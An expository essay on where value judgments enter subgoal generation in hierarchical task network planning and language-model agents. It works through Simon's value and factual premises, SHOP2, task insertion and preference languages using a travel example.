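# Where value judgments enter subgoal generation in hierarchical planning and agent task decomposition

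## How planners and agents produce subgoals, and what counts as a value judgment

Hierarchical planning means pursuing a distant goal by choosing intermediate goals first. A subgoal is an intermediate state or result that a system aims for because reaching it should serve a larger goal, and a subtask is the work of reaching it. For example, someone in Phoenix who wants to be in San Francisco tomorrow must first get a ticket and reach a station or an airport. Researchers have programmed computers to plan this way since the 1970s. More recently, programmers have built AI agents around language models, and many of these agents split a request into steps before starting on it.

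The main reason to split a goal into subgoals is to make the search smaller. If ten actions are possible at every step and a plan needs twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider. If three good subgoals divide the plan into four stretches of five steps, only 400,000 sequences remain (four times 10⁵). Someone or something has to pick those subgoals, and usually more than one set would work. The goal and the facts sometimes determine which set to use, but often the choice depends on a preference that nobody wrote into the goal.

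### Three ways from a goal to subgoals

Four terms recur in work on planning and learning. A state describes how things stand at one moment, for example that a traveller is in Phoenix, has 200 dollars and holds no ticket. An action changes the state. A reward is a number that a learning system receives after acting, and the designer defines rewards so that better performance should earn a higher total. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state.

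A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts with a task, say "travel from Phoenix to San Francisco", and a library of methods. Each method gives one way to break a task into subtasks and the conditions under which it applies. In the classic systems, a person writes every method in advance. One method for travelling might be to buy a bus ticket, get to the bus station and ride. Another might do the same with a flight. The planner picks a method that applies, replaces the task with its subtasks, and repeats this until only executable actions remain. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another method. Because it can use only the methods in its library, it can't plan a trip by train unless someone has written a method that uses one.

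Through trial and error, a hierarchical reinforcement learner comes to favour options that lead to more reward. An option is a reusable course of action with a rule for where it may start, a policy for choosing each action, and a rule for when it stops. For example, an option for getting to the bus station could start anywhere in Phoenix, pick a turn at each corner, and stop at the station door. The learner runs one option until it stops, then chooses the next. The subgoal is usually the state in which an option stops. Some designers write the options by hand, while others use an algorithm to discover them from experience.

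A language-model agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. The harness passes the traveller's request to the model, which writes a list of steps in ordinary words without needing a library of methods: compare buses and flights, pick one, book it, send the confirmation. The harness then has the model carry out the steps with tools such as a web browser. The list depends on the prompt and the model's training, and the same request can produce a different list on another run.

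### Simon's value and factual premises

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later turned to psychology and computing, first encountered the problem of value judgments in city government. As an undergraduate in Chicago, he wrote a paper on how Milwaukee divided scarce money between competing aims. According to Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024), he realized while writing it that value choices determined the meaning of the facts people used.

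In the fourth edition of *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) argues that deciding continues after an organization has fixed its general purpose. He gives the example of a battle, in which the machine gunner does the fighting, but the major deploys the forces and assigns tasks. The major thus supplies the gunner's subgoals by determining where he takes his stand and what his objective will be. In a larger organization, several levels of supervisors stand between the two, and they "transmit, elaborate, and modify" what comes down to them.

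Simon held that such decisions rest on two kinds of premises. Value premises concern which ends to pursue, and include moral and legal constraints. Factual premises concern the world, and so what will achieve those ends. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994), a lecture note that quotes the 1976 edition at length, defines value as "ought's, however certain" and fact as "is'es, however conjectural". Whether a premise is one of value or fact therefore doesn't depend on how sure people are of it.

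Simon's example is a park foreman who chooses among mowing, planting, road maintenance and cleanup. The values in this choice are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreational use that legislation and society have set, and the facts are budgets, work methods and unit costs. The foreman could know exactly what mowing costs and still not know whether it should come before road maintenance. He can't settle this by logic alone either. In a 1983 passage that Spender quotes, Simon wrote that reason needs a set of "should's" and "is's" before it can start, and that any attempt to justify these by logic depends on further ones that somebody has simply postulated.

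TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* describes ends and means as a chain, in which each goal is an end for the goals below it and a means to the goals above it. For a traveler, getting a ticket is the goal of comparing fares and a means to boarding. A subgoal lapses when the facts that supported it change. In an example from the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, people usually don't drive to the supermarket to buy chocolate if they know that the chocolate is gone.

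Simon did not accept a strict division in which values enter only at the top of the means-ends hierarchy. TheorizeIt comes close to describing such a division. In its account, people in high positions make the "what" decisions and people lower down make the "how" decisions. Evidence can validate a means, but only fiat or consensus can validate an end. If so, finding subgoals is purely technical once a user has stated a goal. Simonsen reproduces three limits that Simon placed on the hierarchy, and each has a counterpart in the San Francisco example.

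- The hierarchy obscures the comparative element in deciding. A chain that runs from ticket to bus to San Francisco shows that the bus is a means. It leaves out the flight, which is a means too.
- It does not fully separate facts from values. An overnight bus delivers the traveller and also costs a night's sleep, so whoever picks it as a mere means has already taken a view on the sleep.
- It gives too little weight to time. A non-refundable ticket bought today removes some of tomorrow's alternatives.

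To remedy this, Simon described a decision as three steps: list all the alternative strategies, determine the consequences of each, and compare the sets of consequences. The second step depends on knowledge and the third on values. He thought nobody could carry out this procedure in full, because people have only fragmentary knowledge of consequences, anticipate imperfectly how they will value an outcome, and think of very few of the possible alternatives. They therefore "satisfice", Simon's word for looking for a course of action that is good enough.

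These concessions matter more for subgoals than the three-step scheme does. If the decider looks at only a few alternatives, something has already determined which ones. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) lists the set of alternatives open to choice among the constraints that are not themselves objects of rational calculation. And if the search ends at "good enough", someone has to decide what counts as good enough. Values can therefore enter before the comparison, through the list of alternatives, and at the end, through the stopping level, even when the comparison itself is flawless.

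Simon wrote all this about people in organizations. Simon (1973) later asked whether problems that people regard as ill structured are inaccessible to AI problem solvers in ways that well-structured problems are not. A request to get someone to San Francisco, with no mention of money, comfort or hours, looks much like an ill-structured problem.

### A working test

In Spender's reading of Frank Knight's 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, a person's values enter the analysis when that person judges that the facts underdetermine the situation. This idea can be turned into a test for subgoals. If only one subgoal would serve the stated goal given the known facts, the goal and the facts settle the choice. If several would, and the difference between them matters to someone, choosing among them is a value judgment. The ranking that settles the choice is then an unstated preference unless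 somebody wrote it into the goal.

Suppose two buses run from Phoenix to San Francisco (the figures are invented). One costs 90 dollars and takes 16 hours, and the other costs 130 dollars and takes 15. A timetable settles which bus leaves first, but whether saving an hour is worth 40 dollars is a value judgment. If the traveller values an hour at *v* dollars, the full cost is 90 + 16*v* for the slow bus and 130 + 15*v* for the fast one, so the fast bus is better exactly when *v* is above 40. The prices and travel times determine that threshold but not *v*.

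Telling the planner to be efficient does not settle the choice. Simon's criterion of efficiency selects the cheaper of two alternatives that achieve the same result, or the one that achieves more at the same cost, but here both the cost and the result differ. He conceded, in a line that Simonsen quotes, that the criterion "neither solves nor avoids this problem of comparability". A request for the cheapest bus does settle the choice, because the user has already made the value judgment and put it into the goal. The same booking can therefore involve a value judgment for one traveller but not for another, depending on how much each has said.

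The test has to cover the list of candidate subgoals as well as the choice made from it, because otherwise a system can pass for a bad reason. If a planner has methods only for buses and a single bus runs that day, exactly one subgoal remains. The goal and the facts then seem to determine the subgoal, even though someone decided to give the planner methods only for buses.

An agent that assumes a traveller would pay 40 dollars to save an hour is making a prediction, and the prediction can be wrong. A sceptic might therefore say that *v* is a fact about the traveller, and that what looks like a value judgment is only missing data. This is partly right, but it holds only if *v* exists before anyone asks about it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may have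 no common scale at all. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Trading fares against hours is probably such a case for many travellers, but trading a last evening with a sick parent for a saved hour may not be. Even knowing *v* perfectly would not settle whether the traveller's valuation is the one that should count if, say, an employer is paying.

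Value judgments differ from factual errors in how they can be corrected. If a planner picks the 7 o'clock bus because its timetable is out of date and the bus now leaves at 9, a new timetable fixes the error, but it would not settle a disagreement over the 40 dollars. Many choices involve both facts and values. The chance that a traveller misses a tight connection is a matter of fact, however hard it is to estimate, while how much risk to accept in order to arrive earlier is a value judgment.

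Arbitrary tie-breaks are a separate case. If two buses match in price, comfort and times, a planner may take either. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, a paper on what rationality requires of people who have adopted an end, allows for this in its principle, under which people are not at fault for passing over one sufficient means if they take another that is equally good. But options that are equal for the traveller may not be equal for everyone. An agent that books one trip and takes the first company in the alphabet does little harm. If it books a hundred thousand trips by the same rule, it sends all the tied business to one company, and the other company has reason to care. So with software, whether a difference matters to anyone has to be judged for the rule as well as for the single booking.

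### Five decision points and four parties

Value judgments can enter subgoal generation at five decision points. All three approaches have some version of each, though a particular system may handle one by default, for example by never asking the user anything.

| Decision point | What it decides | On the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | Which subgoals the system is able to propose at all | Buses and flights, but no trains or shared cars |
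| Ranking and pruning | The order in which candidates come up, and the rule for dropping some | Cheapest first; ignore anything over 20 hours |
| Subtask score | The reward, cost or rating for work on a subtask, as distinct from the reward of the whole task | A point for every dollar below the average fare |
| Completion criterion | Whether a subtask is finished | A seat on hold, a paid ticket, or a confirmation in the traveller's inbox |
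| Referral to the user | Whether an open choice goes back to the person who set the goal | Ask about the 40 dollars, or just book |

Choosing the completion criterion involves a value judgment, and it is the easiest of these to overlook because, once the criterion is set, whether the task is finished is largely a matter of fact. For example, the traveller either has the confirmation or doesn't. But if a bus takes passengers bound for San Francisco only as far as Oakland, across the bay, whether they have arrived depends on what they wanted to do in San Francisco and how much they mind another train ride.

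The preference that settles an open choice can come from the designer, the user, the algorithm or the model. The designer supplies it by writing the methods, the rewards or the harness. The user may have a preference missing from the request, such as a dislike of flying, which the system could infer from past bookings. The algorithm can bias the outcome through its procedure alone. For example, a search that tries methods in file order and stops at the first complete plan will favour methods listed earlier. The model can bias the outcome through regularities learned in training, for instance if it lists flights before buses whenever nobody has mentioned money.

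Saying that an algorithm or model has a preference means only that it regularly selects one kind of outcome over another. Simon used "selection" in a similarly minimal sense, to mean that whoever follows one course of action forgoes the others. He counted a typist's reflex in hitting a key as selection, even though it involves no deliberation. Separating the designer's preferences from the algorithm's is harder, because a person chose the algorithm. A workable rule is to attribute a preference to the designer if the designer intended it, and to the algorithm if it follows from a procedure chosen for other reasons, such as speed.

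These parties may also want different things. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* criticizes Simon's *Administrative Behavior* for assuming a coherent relation between higher goals and the intermediate goals below them, and for leaving out mixed motives, conflicts of interest and disagreement inside the organization. The same objection applies to software. A company that earns a commission on flights has a reason to put the flight method at the top of the file. A traveller who asked only to be in San Francisco tomorrow will still get there, but the price and means of travel will be ones that suit the company.

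## What the formal definition of a task network leaves to its author

A formal definition of HTN planning lets us identify exactly which choices are left to the person who writes the methods. The definition below follows *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011), which simplifies the formalism to prove theorems about it. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (Bercher, Alford and Höller, 2019) uses nearly the same definition. A planning problem has four parts.

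- The initial state is the set of facts that hold at the start, such as "at Phoenix" and "has money". Any fact outside the set counts as false.
- An operator describes an executable action by three sets of facts: its preconditions *pre*, the facts *add* that it makes true and the facts *del* that it makes false. The action can run in state *s* if *pre* ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the state (*s* \ *del*) ∪ *add*.
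- A task network is a set of tasks with a partial order, which fixes for some pairs of tasks which one comes first. A primitive task corresponds to an operator, and a compound task still needs breaking down. The initial task network contains the work to be done, here the single compound task Travel(Phoenix, San Francisco).
- A method is a pair (*c*, *tn*), which allows the planner to replace the compound task *c* with the network *tn*. The new tasks inherit the place of *c* in the order.

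A solution is a task network that the planner can reach from the initial one by applying methods. It must contain no compound tasks, and its actions must have at least one ordering that respects the partial order and in which every action's preconditions hold when it is executed.

This definition includes no goal state. A planner without methods receives the goal "be in San Francisco" and searches for any sequence of actions that makes it true, while an HTN planner receives a task and searches for a permitted way of performing it. Only the methods ensure that performing Travel gets the traveler to San Francisco, unless the author adds a check on the final state. Geier and Bercher point out that an author can do this by ending the initial network with a dummy task whose precondition is the goal.

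### Four ways to San Francisco, two solutions

Kambhampati, Mali and Srivastava (1998) use a small travel domain in *Hybrid Planning for Partially Hierarchical Domains*. A domain is a set of actions and the methods that use them. They call a method a reduction schema. Travel breaks down into Gobybus or Gobytrain. Gobybus breaks down into getting on the bus, buying a ticket on board and getting off at the destination, and Gobytrain has similar steps. The domain also has an action called Hitchhike, which no method uses.

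| Plan | Reaches San Francisco | Solution to the task Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the bus, buy a ticket, get out | Yes | Yes, through Gobybus |
| Take the train with a ticket | Yes | Yes, through Gobytrain |
| Get into the bus, get out | Yes | No, because the method for Gobybus includes buying a ticket |
| Hitchhike | Yes | No, because no method contains Hitchhike |

The actions alone would allow all four plans, since getting out of a bus in San Francisco puts a person there with or without a ticket. But a solution must also parse, as a sentence does under a grammar, which means its steps must trace back to the initial task through the methods. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore describe methods as a user's "prescriptions about what constitute good plans", and say that plans which parse respect the user's intent.

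The "user" here is the person who wrote the methods, as they add in a parenthesis. The lecture slides *Task Decomposition (HTN) Planning* also treat the designer as the user, describing schemas both as something the designer gives and as an encoding of user intent. The traveller is someone else, who may never have been asked which options are acceptable. Hitchhiking is free and carries risks that some people accept and others don't, so neither the stated goal nor the facts rule it out. The author does so by omitting it from the methods. The author excludes riding without a ticket in the same way, although that is also illegal and most passengers would agree with excluding it.

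The methods do not record why a plan is missing. The author may have wanted to forbid it, assumed nobody would want it, or never thought of it, and the planner behaves the same way in each case.

### Schema completeness and planner completeness

An HTN planner that never proposes hitchhiking can still be complete in the usual sense. Kambhampati and colleagues say a planner has planner completeness if it can return every solution that parses under the methods it was given. The methods have schema completeness if they cover all desirable solutions for all problems of interest. A good search algorithm can guarantee planner completeness, but they hold that no algorithm is responsible for schema completeness, just as none is responsible for whether an action is described correctly.

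No algorithm can guarantee schema completeness, the property that every desirable plan parses, because the planning problem determines which plans parse but not which are desirable. Suppose two travel agencies use identical methods for buses and trains, one for executives who would never hitchhike and the other for students who would gladly do so. The methods are schema-complete for the executives but not for the students. An algorithm checking for schema completeness would receive the same input from both agencies and give the same answer, so it would be wrong about one of them.

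The agencies could try to estimate *D* from past bookings. But customers whose agency offers only buses and trains will have booked only buses and trains, so the data would make the methods look complete. Someone has to ask about plans that the system has never offered. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking methods interactively, which they admit can be tedious. They found very little acknowledgement of this need in the literature on HTN applications, and the exception they name is Chien's work on a NASA image-processing domain.

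*SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003) describes an HTN planner that won one of the top four awards at the 2002 International Planning Competition. The planner's completeness guarantee is that it will generate a correct plan if its methods and operators can generate a solution. At the 2000 competition, the team behind its predecessor, SHOP, made mistakes in two of the domain descriptions it had written by hand. SHOP then returned incorrect plans, and the judges disqualified it from those two domains. The judges could do this because the organizers had published official descriptions of the actions. Methods for travelling to San Francisco can't be checked this way, because no official list exists of the ways a traveller would be content to get there.

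### Prescriptions or search advice

Many planning researchers would resist calling methods value judgments, because they see them mainly as advice that speeds up the search. Bercher and colleagues report that researchers at first saw hierarchies as a way of giving planners advice again, after a period when the common philosophy was to model the physics of a domain and leave advice out. Nau and colleagues also stress performance, noting that such knowledge can sometimes reduce a problem from exponential to polynomial time and that SHOP2 solved 899 of the 904 competition problems it attempted. But they also compare methods to "standard operating procedures", which is closer to a prescription, since an organization's standard procedure is how it wants a job done.

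One can test which description fits a method by having the planner return every plan for the problems of interest, first with the method and then without it. If deleting the method changes only the running time, the method was advice. If some plans disappear, it also helped determine what counted as a solution.

In the travel domain, deleting the method that leads from Travel to Gobytrain removes every train journey, so that method is more than advice. If the author had added a shortcut from Travel straight to the three bus steps, the shortcut would be advice, because deleting it would remove no plan. The same steps could still be reached through Gobybus. A single library can contain both kinds of method, so one has to ask of each method whether deleting it would remove any plans.

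The test can't be fully automated, because Geier and Bercher prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary HTN problem has a solution. Any such problem can be given a new top-level task whose only method leads to the original network. Deleting that method changes the set of plans exactly when the original problem has a solution, so an algorithm that could always run the test could also decide whether that solution exists. Small domains without recursion, like this one, don't have this problem.

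The other limit is that excluding a plan doesn't always reflect a value judgment. Bercher and colleagues describe a home entertainment system in which the methods specify how to connect a Blu-ray player to a television, either directly or through another device. The state contains no facts about where the video signal flows, because the methods handle the routing. A sequence that the methods exclude may therefore leave the television without a picture. Identifying a value judgment thus also requires checking whether the excluded plan would have achieved the goal in the world. Hitchhiking would have, so its exclusion is a value judgment, while excluding a plan that wires the television badly is a matter of fact.

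In an example that Bercher and colleagues take from Goldman, doctors know that a course of treatment leads to a good outcome, but the causes are hard to model as changes of state. A method can store the treatment as a recipe. Excluding other treatments then reflects partly ignorance of their effects and partly a judgment about how much risk a patient should bear to discover them.

TLPlan and TALPlanner, two rivals of SHOP2 in the 2002 competition, reverse the default. Their rules specify which states to avoid, and the planners may search anywhere else, whereas SHOP2 searches only the options its methods generate. If an author forgets about hitchhiking, SHOP2 therefore excludes it, but TLPlan allows it if the action is in the domain. Neither default is neutral, because an author who gives no thought to ticketless travel will probably prefer SHOP2's result, while a student with no money may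 prefer TLPlan's.

### What changes when two methods swap places

When the methods allow several plans, the planner usually has to deliver one. In the published pseudocode for SHOP2, the planner chooses "nondeterministically" among the applicable methods, so the definition permits any choice, but a computer has to try them in some order. SHOP2 searches depth first, following one choice to the end before trying another.

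The order in which an author writes alternatives matters more when they are branches of one method than when they are separate methods. According to *Documentation for JSHOP2* (Ilghami, 2006), the manual for the Java version of SHOP2, the planner may consider all of a task's separate methods regardless of order. Branches within a method, each with its own precondition and subtasks, work like "if, else if" in a programming language, so the planner considers a later branch only if it can't satisfy the precondition of any earlier one. In the manual's example, a diner with both a fork and a spoon always eats with the fork because the fork's branch comes first.

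Suppose that a bus and a train both run from Phoenix to San Francisco, and that the author swaps the two entries.

| How the author writes the two ways | If the planner stops at the first plan | If it returns every plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods, bus first | Bus, if the program tries methods in file order | Bus and train |
| Two methods, train first | Train, if the program tries methods in file order | Train and bus |
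| One method, bus branch first | Bus | Bus only |
| One method, train branch first | Train | Train only |

With separate methods, the swap is harmless as long as someone looks at all the plans. JSHOP2 can return the first plan, a set number of plans or all of them. SHOP3, the current version, stops at the first plan it finds by default, according to the *SHOP3 Manual*. The manual also warns against using random search on normal SHOP3 domains because they have "order-dependent semantics", which means that authors rely on the order to convey part of the meaning.

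With branches, the swap changes which plans exist, and can even leave the traveller without one. Suppose the bus branch requires only that a bus runs today, and every seat turns out to be sold when the planner reaches the ticket purchase. With two separate methods, the planner would back up and try the train, but with one method it would report failure, because satisfying the bus precondition ruled out the train.

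Preconditions can contain value judgments that look like facts. To illustrate the syntax, Ilghami defines a place as within walking distance if it is at most two miles from home in good weather, or one mile in bad. The distances and the weather are facts, but someone with a bad knee or a heavy bag would set different limits. In the manual's example, the weather is good, a convenience store is one mile away and a supermarket is two, so both qualify. If the author puts the keyword ":first" before the condition, the planner uses only the first match it finds, which here is the convenience store. It never considers the supermarket, even if the convenience store leads to no valid plan.

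Nau and colleagues deliberately used ordering to get plans that did well on a problem's objective, such as saving fuel or time. In one competition domain, planes could either "fly" or "zoom", which was faster but burned more fuel. They note that if the objective is always to save fuel, the author can write methods that only fly. If it is to save time, always zooming may not work, since the extra fuel can mean stops for refuelling. SHOP2 also has a "sort-by" command, which can make it first try the plane that needs the least fuel to pick up a passenger. In every official trial, they relied on the methods and sorting to optimize plans, rather than on an exhaustive search for the best plan. In preliminary tests without a time limit, that search failed to finish in an acceptable time on all but the smallest problems.

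In the competition this was legitimate, because each problem stated an objective and the authors were putting somebody else's values into their methods. Many tasks outside competitions have no stated objective, and an author who writes "fly" for one of them because fuel usually matters has settled the trade-off between fuel and time for every later user. Researchers have since developed languages that let users state their own preferences over methods.

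Branch order can also decide who is rescued first. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) simulates a boat that rescues tsunami survivors. One method sets the boat's goals by taking the first branch that applies. In order, the branches are to deliver survivors to base when the boat is full, rescue people whose positions it remembers, look for people whom waves have washed off its deck, and survey the coasts. So if the boat has just discovered at base that a passenger is missing, and it also remembers the position of a survivor elsewhere, it goes for the survivor. This order has a factual justification, since a known position is easier to reach than an unknown one. But the task of finding and rescuing survivors is compatible with either order, and swapping the two branches would send the boat back for the lost passenger first.

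### Inserting actions the author did not foresee

Critics of HTN planning have long complained that it makes an agent less able to respond to situations the author did not anticipate. One remedy, called task insertion, lets the planner add actions that no method includes. A newer remedy is to ask a language model for the missing method, as the planner ChatHTN does. If task insertion worked without limit, an author's omissions would matter much less.

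Under Geier and Bercher's definition of task insertion, the planner must still use methods to break down the initial task until only primitive tasks remain. It may then insert any primitive action in the domain, any number of times and at any point, and add ordering constraints, but it may not remove anything. A plan is therefore admissible if it can be executed and contains every step of some complete decomposition in the order the methods require.

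Suppose the traveller has no cash, and the domain has an action for withdrawing cash that no method mentions. Without insertion, the planner fails because buying a ticket requires money. With insertion, it adds a trip to the cash machine before the bus journey, which the author would surely approve of. Hitchhiking to San Francisco instead of taking the bus is still inadmissible. The planner can add a lift to the plan, but Travel must still go through one of the methods, so every solution must contain a ticketed journey by bus or train.

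So insertion preserves an author's instructions about what to do and in what order. It can break other intentions:

- The author may have meant the listed steps to be the only ones. With insertion, a plan may include a lift from a stranger on the way to the bus station.
- A condition may have to hold between two steps. In the method for the bus given by Kambhampati and colleagues, the traveller must keep the ticket until the end of the ride. Geier and Bercher's simplified formalism has no such conditions, so if the domain contains an action for reselling tickets, a plan may resell this one halfway. Later researchers added such conditions back, Bercher and colleagues report.
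- The result of a task may have to last. In the home entertainment system, a plan may connect the player to the television and then unplug it, and it still counts as having performed the task.
- Two kinds of step may have to match in number. An author can write a recursive method in which every tool taken from a box is later put back. With insertion, a plan may take out one more tool and leave it on the floor.

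A planner that looks for short plans would have no reason to unplug a cable for its own sake, but it might have one if another task needed that cable. Bercher and colleagues advise care with insertion where the hierarchy models the physics of a domain, but consider it suitable where the hierarchy is only advice on how to achieve something. The same caution applies to prescriptions, especially prohibitions.

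The tool example fails because recursion loses its force once insertion is allowed. Geier and Bercher show that if a compound task appears again somewhere below itself in a decomposition, the planner can cut out the loop and put the missing actions back by insertion. A decomposition without loops can be no deeper than the number of compound tasks, |*C*|, so it has at most *b*^|*C*| steps, where *b* is the number of tasks in the largest method. Between two steps the planner never needs more than 2^|*L*| inserted actions, where |*L*| is the number of facts, because a longer stretch would return to a state it had already visited. If any solution exists, there is therefore one with at most

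*b*^|*C*| × (2^|*L*| + 1)

steps. With three compound tasks, at most three tasks per method and seven facts (at Phoenix, at San Francisco, on the bus, on the train, and having money, a bus ticket or a train ticket), the limit is 27 × 129 = 3,483. The bus plan needs three steps, so the limit is very loose, but it is finite. A planner could in principle check every plan up to that length, so with insertion the question of whether a solution exists becomes decidable. The price is that the author can no longer use recursion to rule plans out.

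Kambhampati and colleagues had proposed a remedy that could admit hitchhiking. Their planner starts from the goal of being in San Francisco instead of the task Travel, and it may use an action directly to reach that goal if no method contains the action. Hitchhike qualifies, although they would have the planner prefer plans that parse under the methods. Getting out of a bus does not qualify, because the method for Gobybus contains it, so ticketless travel remains excluded. An author who also wants to exclude hitchhiking can declare the condition of being at a place "hierarchicalized", which means that all desirable ways of achieving it parse under the methods.

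By the deletion test, the compound tasks in this scheme affect which plans are admissible, although Geier and Bercher describe them as only an efficiency boost. Suppose the author makes no such declaration and deletes the method that breaks Gobybus into its three steps. No method now contains getting out of the bus, so the planner may use that action directly, and a plan with no ticket becomes admissible. If the author does make the declaration, the judgment about hitchhiking is at least written down in one line, where a traveller or a colleague could find it and object. The planner cannot verify that line, because it is a claim of schema completeness for a single condition.

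## Experiments that give task-network planners a user's preferences

A user who disagrees with whoever wrote an HTN planner's methods normally has no way to tell the planner. Researchers have tried letting users write their preferences as formulas, inferring preferences from past behaviour, and having the planner ask an expert as it works. Nearly all the tests measured whether a program could satisfy preferences supplied by researchers or simulated users.

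### Writing a preference down

Sohrabi and McIlraith (2008), in *On Planning with Preferences in HTN*, designed a language called LPH in which a user can favour one method over another. One of their formulas for arranging a trip is

apply′(by-car-trans)[0] ≫ apply′(by-flight)[0.4]

In words, the user would rather have the planner arrange transport with the car method than with the flight method. The numbers are weights, and lower is better. A plan that uses the car method gets 0 and one that uses the flight method gets 0.4. A plan that uses neither gets the worst weight, which is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second formula has a condition in front of the colon:

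occ(arrange-local-trans) : (∃*c*) occ′(book-car(*c*, Enterprise))

This means that if the planner is arranging local transport, the user wants it to book some car *c* from the rental company Enterprise. If the condition doesn't hold, the plan gets 0 for this formula.

These are soft constraints. A hard constraint in a method eliminates any plan that breaks it, while a soft one only lowers the plan's rank. Suppose a traveller prefers never to pay by Mastercard, another of the paper's examples, and the last seat on the bus can only be bought with one. With a hard constraint, the planner would find no trip out of Phoenix, but with a soft one it could return the bus trip with a poor weight.

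LPH ranks only plans that the methods already permit. A student could write a formula expressing a preference for hitchhiking, but if no method contains that action, no plan can satisfy the formula. By leaving the action out, the method writer imposes a hard constraint that the user can't soften.

### Combining several preferences

Most travellers have more than one preference, so the planner needs a rule for combining them. LPH joins preferences with a conjunction, whose weight is formally defined as the largest, and therefore worst, of the individual weights, so a plan is rated by the preference it satisfies least. The paper's prose describes the conjunction's weight as the smallest, but the formal definition makes more sense because lower weights are better.

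The same two authors and a colleague chose a different rule for their next planner, described in *HTN Planning with Preferences* (Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith, 2009). The paper adds preferences over tasks and methods to PDDL3, a version of the standard input language for planners. In PDDL3, a user can attach a penalty to each preference, say 40 for one and 20 for another, and have the planner minimize the total penalty for the preferences a plan violates.

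The two rules can disagree about the same trips. In this invented example, a traveller has given weights to three aspects of a trip.

| | Trip A | Trip B |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0 | 0.4 |
| Hotel | 0 | 0.4 |
| Payment card | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Largest weight | 0.6 | **0.4** |
| Sum of weights | **0.6** | 1.2 |

Trip B is better by the largest weight, because nothing about it is worse than 0.4, but trip A is better by the sum, because two of its three parts are exactly what the traveller wanted. Whether one bad disappointment outweighs three mild ones can't be worked out from the traveller's three rankings. In both planners, the designer of the language decided that by choosing the rule.

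The rules also differ when a preference can't be satisfied. If the student adds the hitchhiking formula to an LPH conjunction, every plan gets a 1 for it. The conjunction takes the largest weight, so all plans tie at 1 and the student's other preferences no longer affect the ranking. Under the sum, the formula adds the same amount to every plan and leaves their order unchanged. Sohrabi and McIlraith's travel example comes close to this problem. It joins the Enterprise formula to one for a local rental car from Avis or, failing that, National, so any plan with only one rental car must completely fail one of the two. The paper mentions sorting tied plans lexicographically, but its definition of the weights doesn't include this step.

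A planner can also avoid picking a rule by returning several plans for the user to choose from. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2009) take this approach in *Planning with partial preference models*, because the exact trade-off between objectives is often unknown. The usual set contains every plan that no other plan beats on all objectives. Trips A and B would both be in it, since each is better than the other on at least one objective. Finding the whole set takes a great deal of computation for many problems, so they look for a representative subset. The traveller then makes the trade-off, although someone still has to decide which objectives count and what makes a subset representative.

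### How well the planners optimized

Sohrabi and McIlraith built LPH into HTNPREF, a planner that extends SHOP2. It gives each unfinished plan an optimistic weight by assuming that every preference the plan hasn't yet broken will be satisfied, and it works on the plan with the best weight first. Once that plan is complete, no other plan can beat it, because even the optimistic weights of the others are no better. Sohrabi and McIlraith prove that HTNPREF returns an optimal plan, so the experiments tested only how fast it finds one.

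The experiments compared HTNPREF with SHOP2 on 24 problems, 12 about flying people between cities and 12 about delivering packages. SHOP2 had to generate every plan the methods allowed, and its reported times exclude ranking them. HTNPREF was still faster on all but the first problem in each domain. On one flying problem with 4,491 possible plans, HTNPREF took 128 seconds and SHOP2 took 492. SHOP2 reached the 900-second limit on six problems, all of which HTNPREF solved within 238 seconds.

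Sohrabi and colleagues tested their later planner, HTNPLAN-P, against SGPlan5 and HPLAN-P, the top performers in the preference tracks of the 2006 International Planning Competition. Each planner had an hour per problem. The table shows the number of problems on which each planner did at least as well as all the others, so a tie for best counts for each tied planner.

| Domain | Problems | HTNPLAN-P, looking ahead | SGPlan5 | HPLAN-P |
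|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 41 | 37 | 1 | 17 |
| Rovers | 20 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Trucks | 20 | 15 | 11 | 2 |

HTNPLAN-P and SGPlan5 solved all 81 problems, but HPLAN-P solved only 11 of the rover problems and 4 of the truck problems. The travel problems included many conflicting preferences. One problem had 134 preferences, with 54 conflicts over the choice of transport. No plan can satisfy all of those, so the penalties determine which ones a plan leaves unsatisfied.

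This comparison provides little evidence about preferences over methods, the new feature of the language. Sohrabi and colleagues wrote 18 further travel problems that used this feature, but they compared only two versions of their own planner on them. The main result is that methods combined with a good search produce plans that score well on ordinary preferences about states.

HTNPLAN-P keeps looking for better plans after it finds the first. Measured by total penalty, the last plan improved on the first by an average of 72 percent in the truck domain, 40 percent in the rover domain and 8 percent in the travel domain. A planner that stops at its first plan, as SHOP3 does by default, can therefore miss a lot of what the user asked for. HTNPLAN-P guarantees the best plan that the methods allow, but only if it exhausts the search and the penalties meet certain conditions.

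Sohrabi and colleagues decided against writing preferences directly into the methods because they wanted users to share methods and keep their own preferences. They also wanted preferences to depend on the larger task. A user might pay for a rental car with American Express, which includes free collision cover, but pay for a flight with a card that earns travel points. Both bookings end in the same payment action, so a preference attached to that action alone would apply to both. Keeping methods and preferences in separate files also makes it easier to see who made each judgment, at least for judgments about plans that the methods permit.

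### Learning preferences from past trips

Writing formulas is slow and error-prone. In 2009, Li, Kambhampati and Yoon proposed learning a task network from plans a user had carried out, with no methods supplied in advance. Their probabilistic HTN gives each method a probability, and a more probable plan counts as more preferred. In the travel example, Travel breaks down into the train journey with probability 0.8 and the bus journey with probability 0.2.

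The learner treats plans as sentences and actions as words. It looks for pairs of actions that often occur together, such as getting in and getting out, and invents a task for each pair. It repeats this until it can parse every observed plan, then adjusts the probabilities to match how often the user did each thing. Nobody has to write the methods, but the learner can only build them from observed plans, so a user who has never hitchhiked, for whatever reason, gets a network without hitchhiking.

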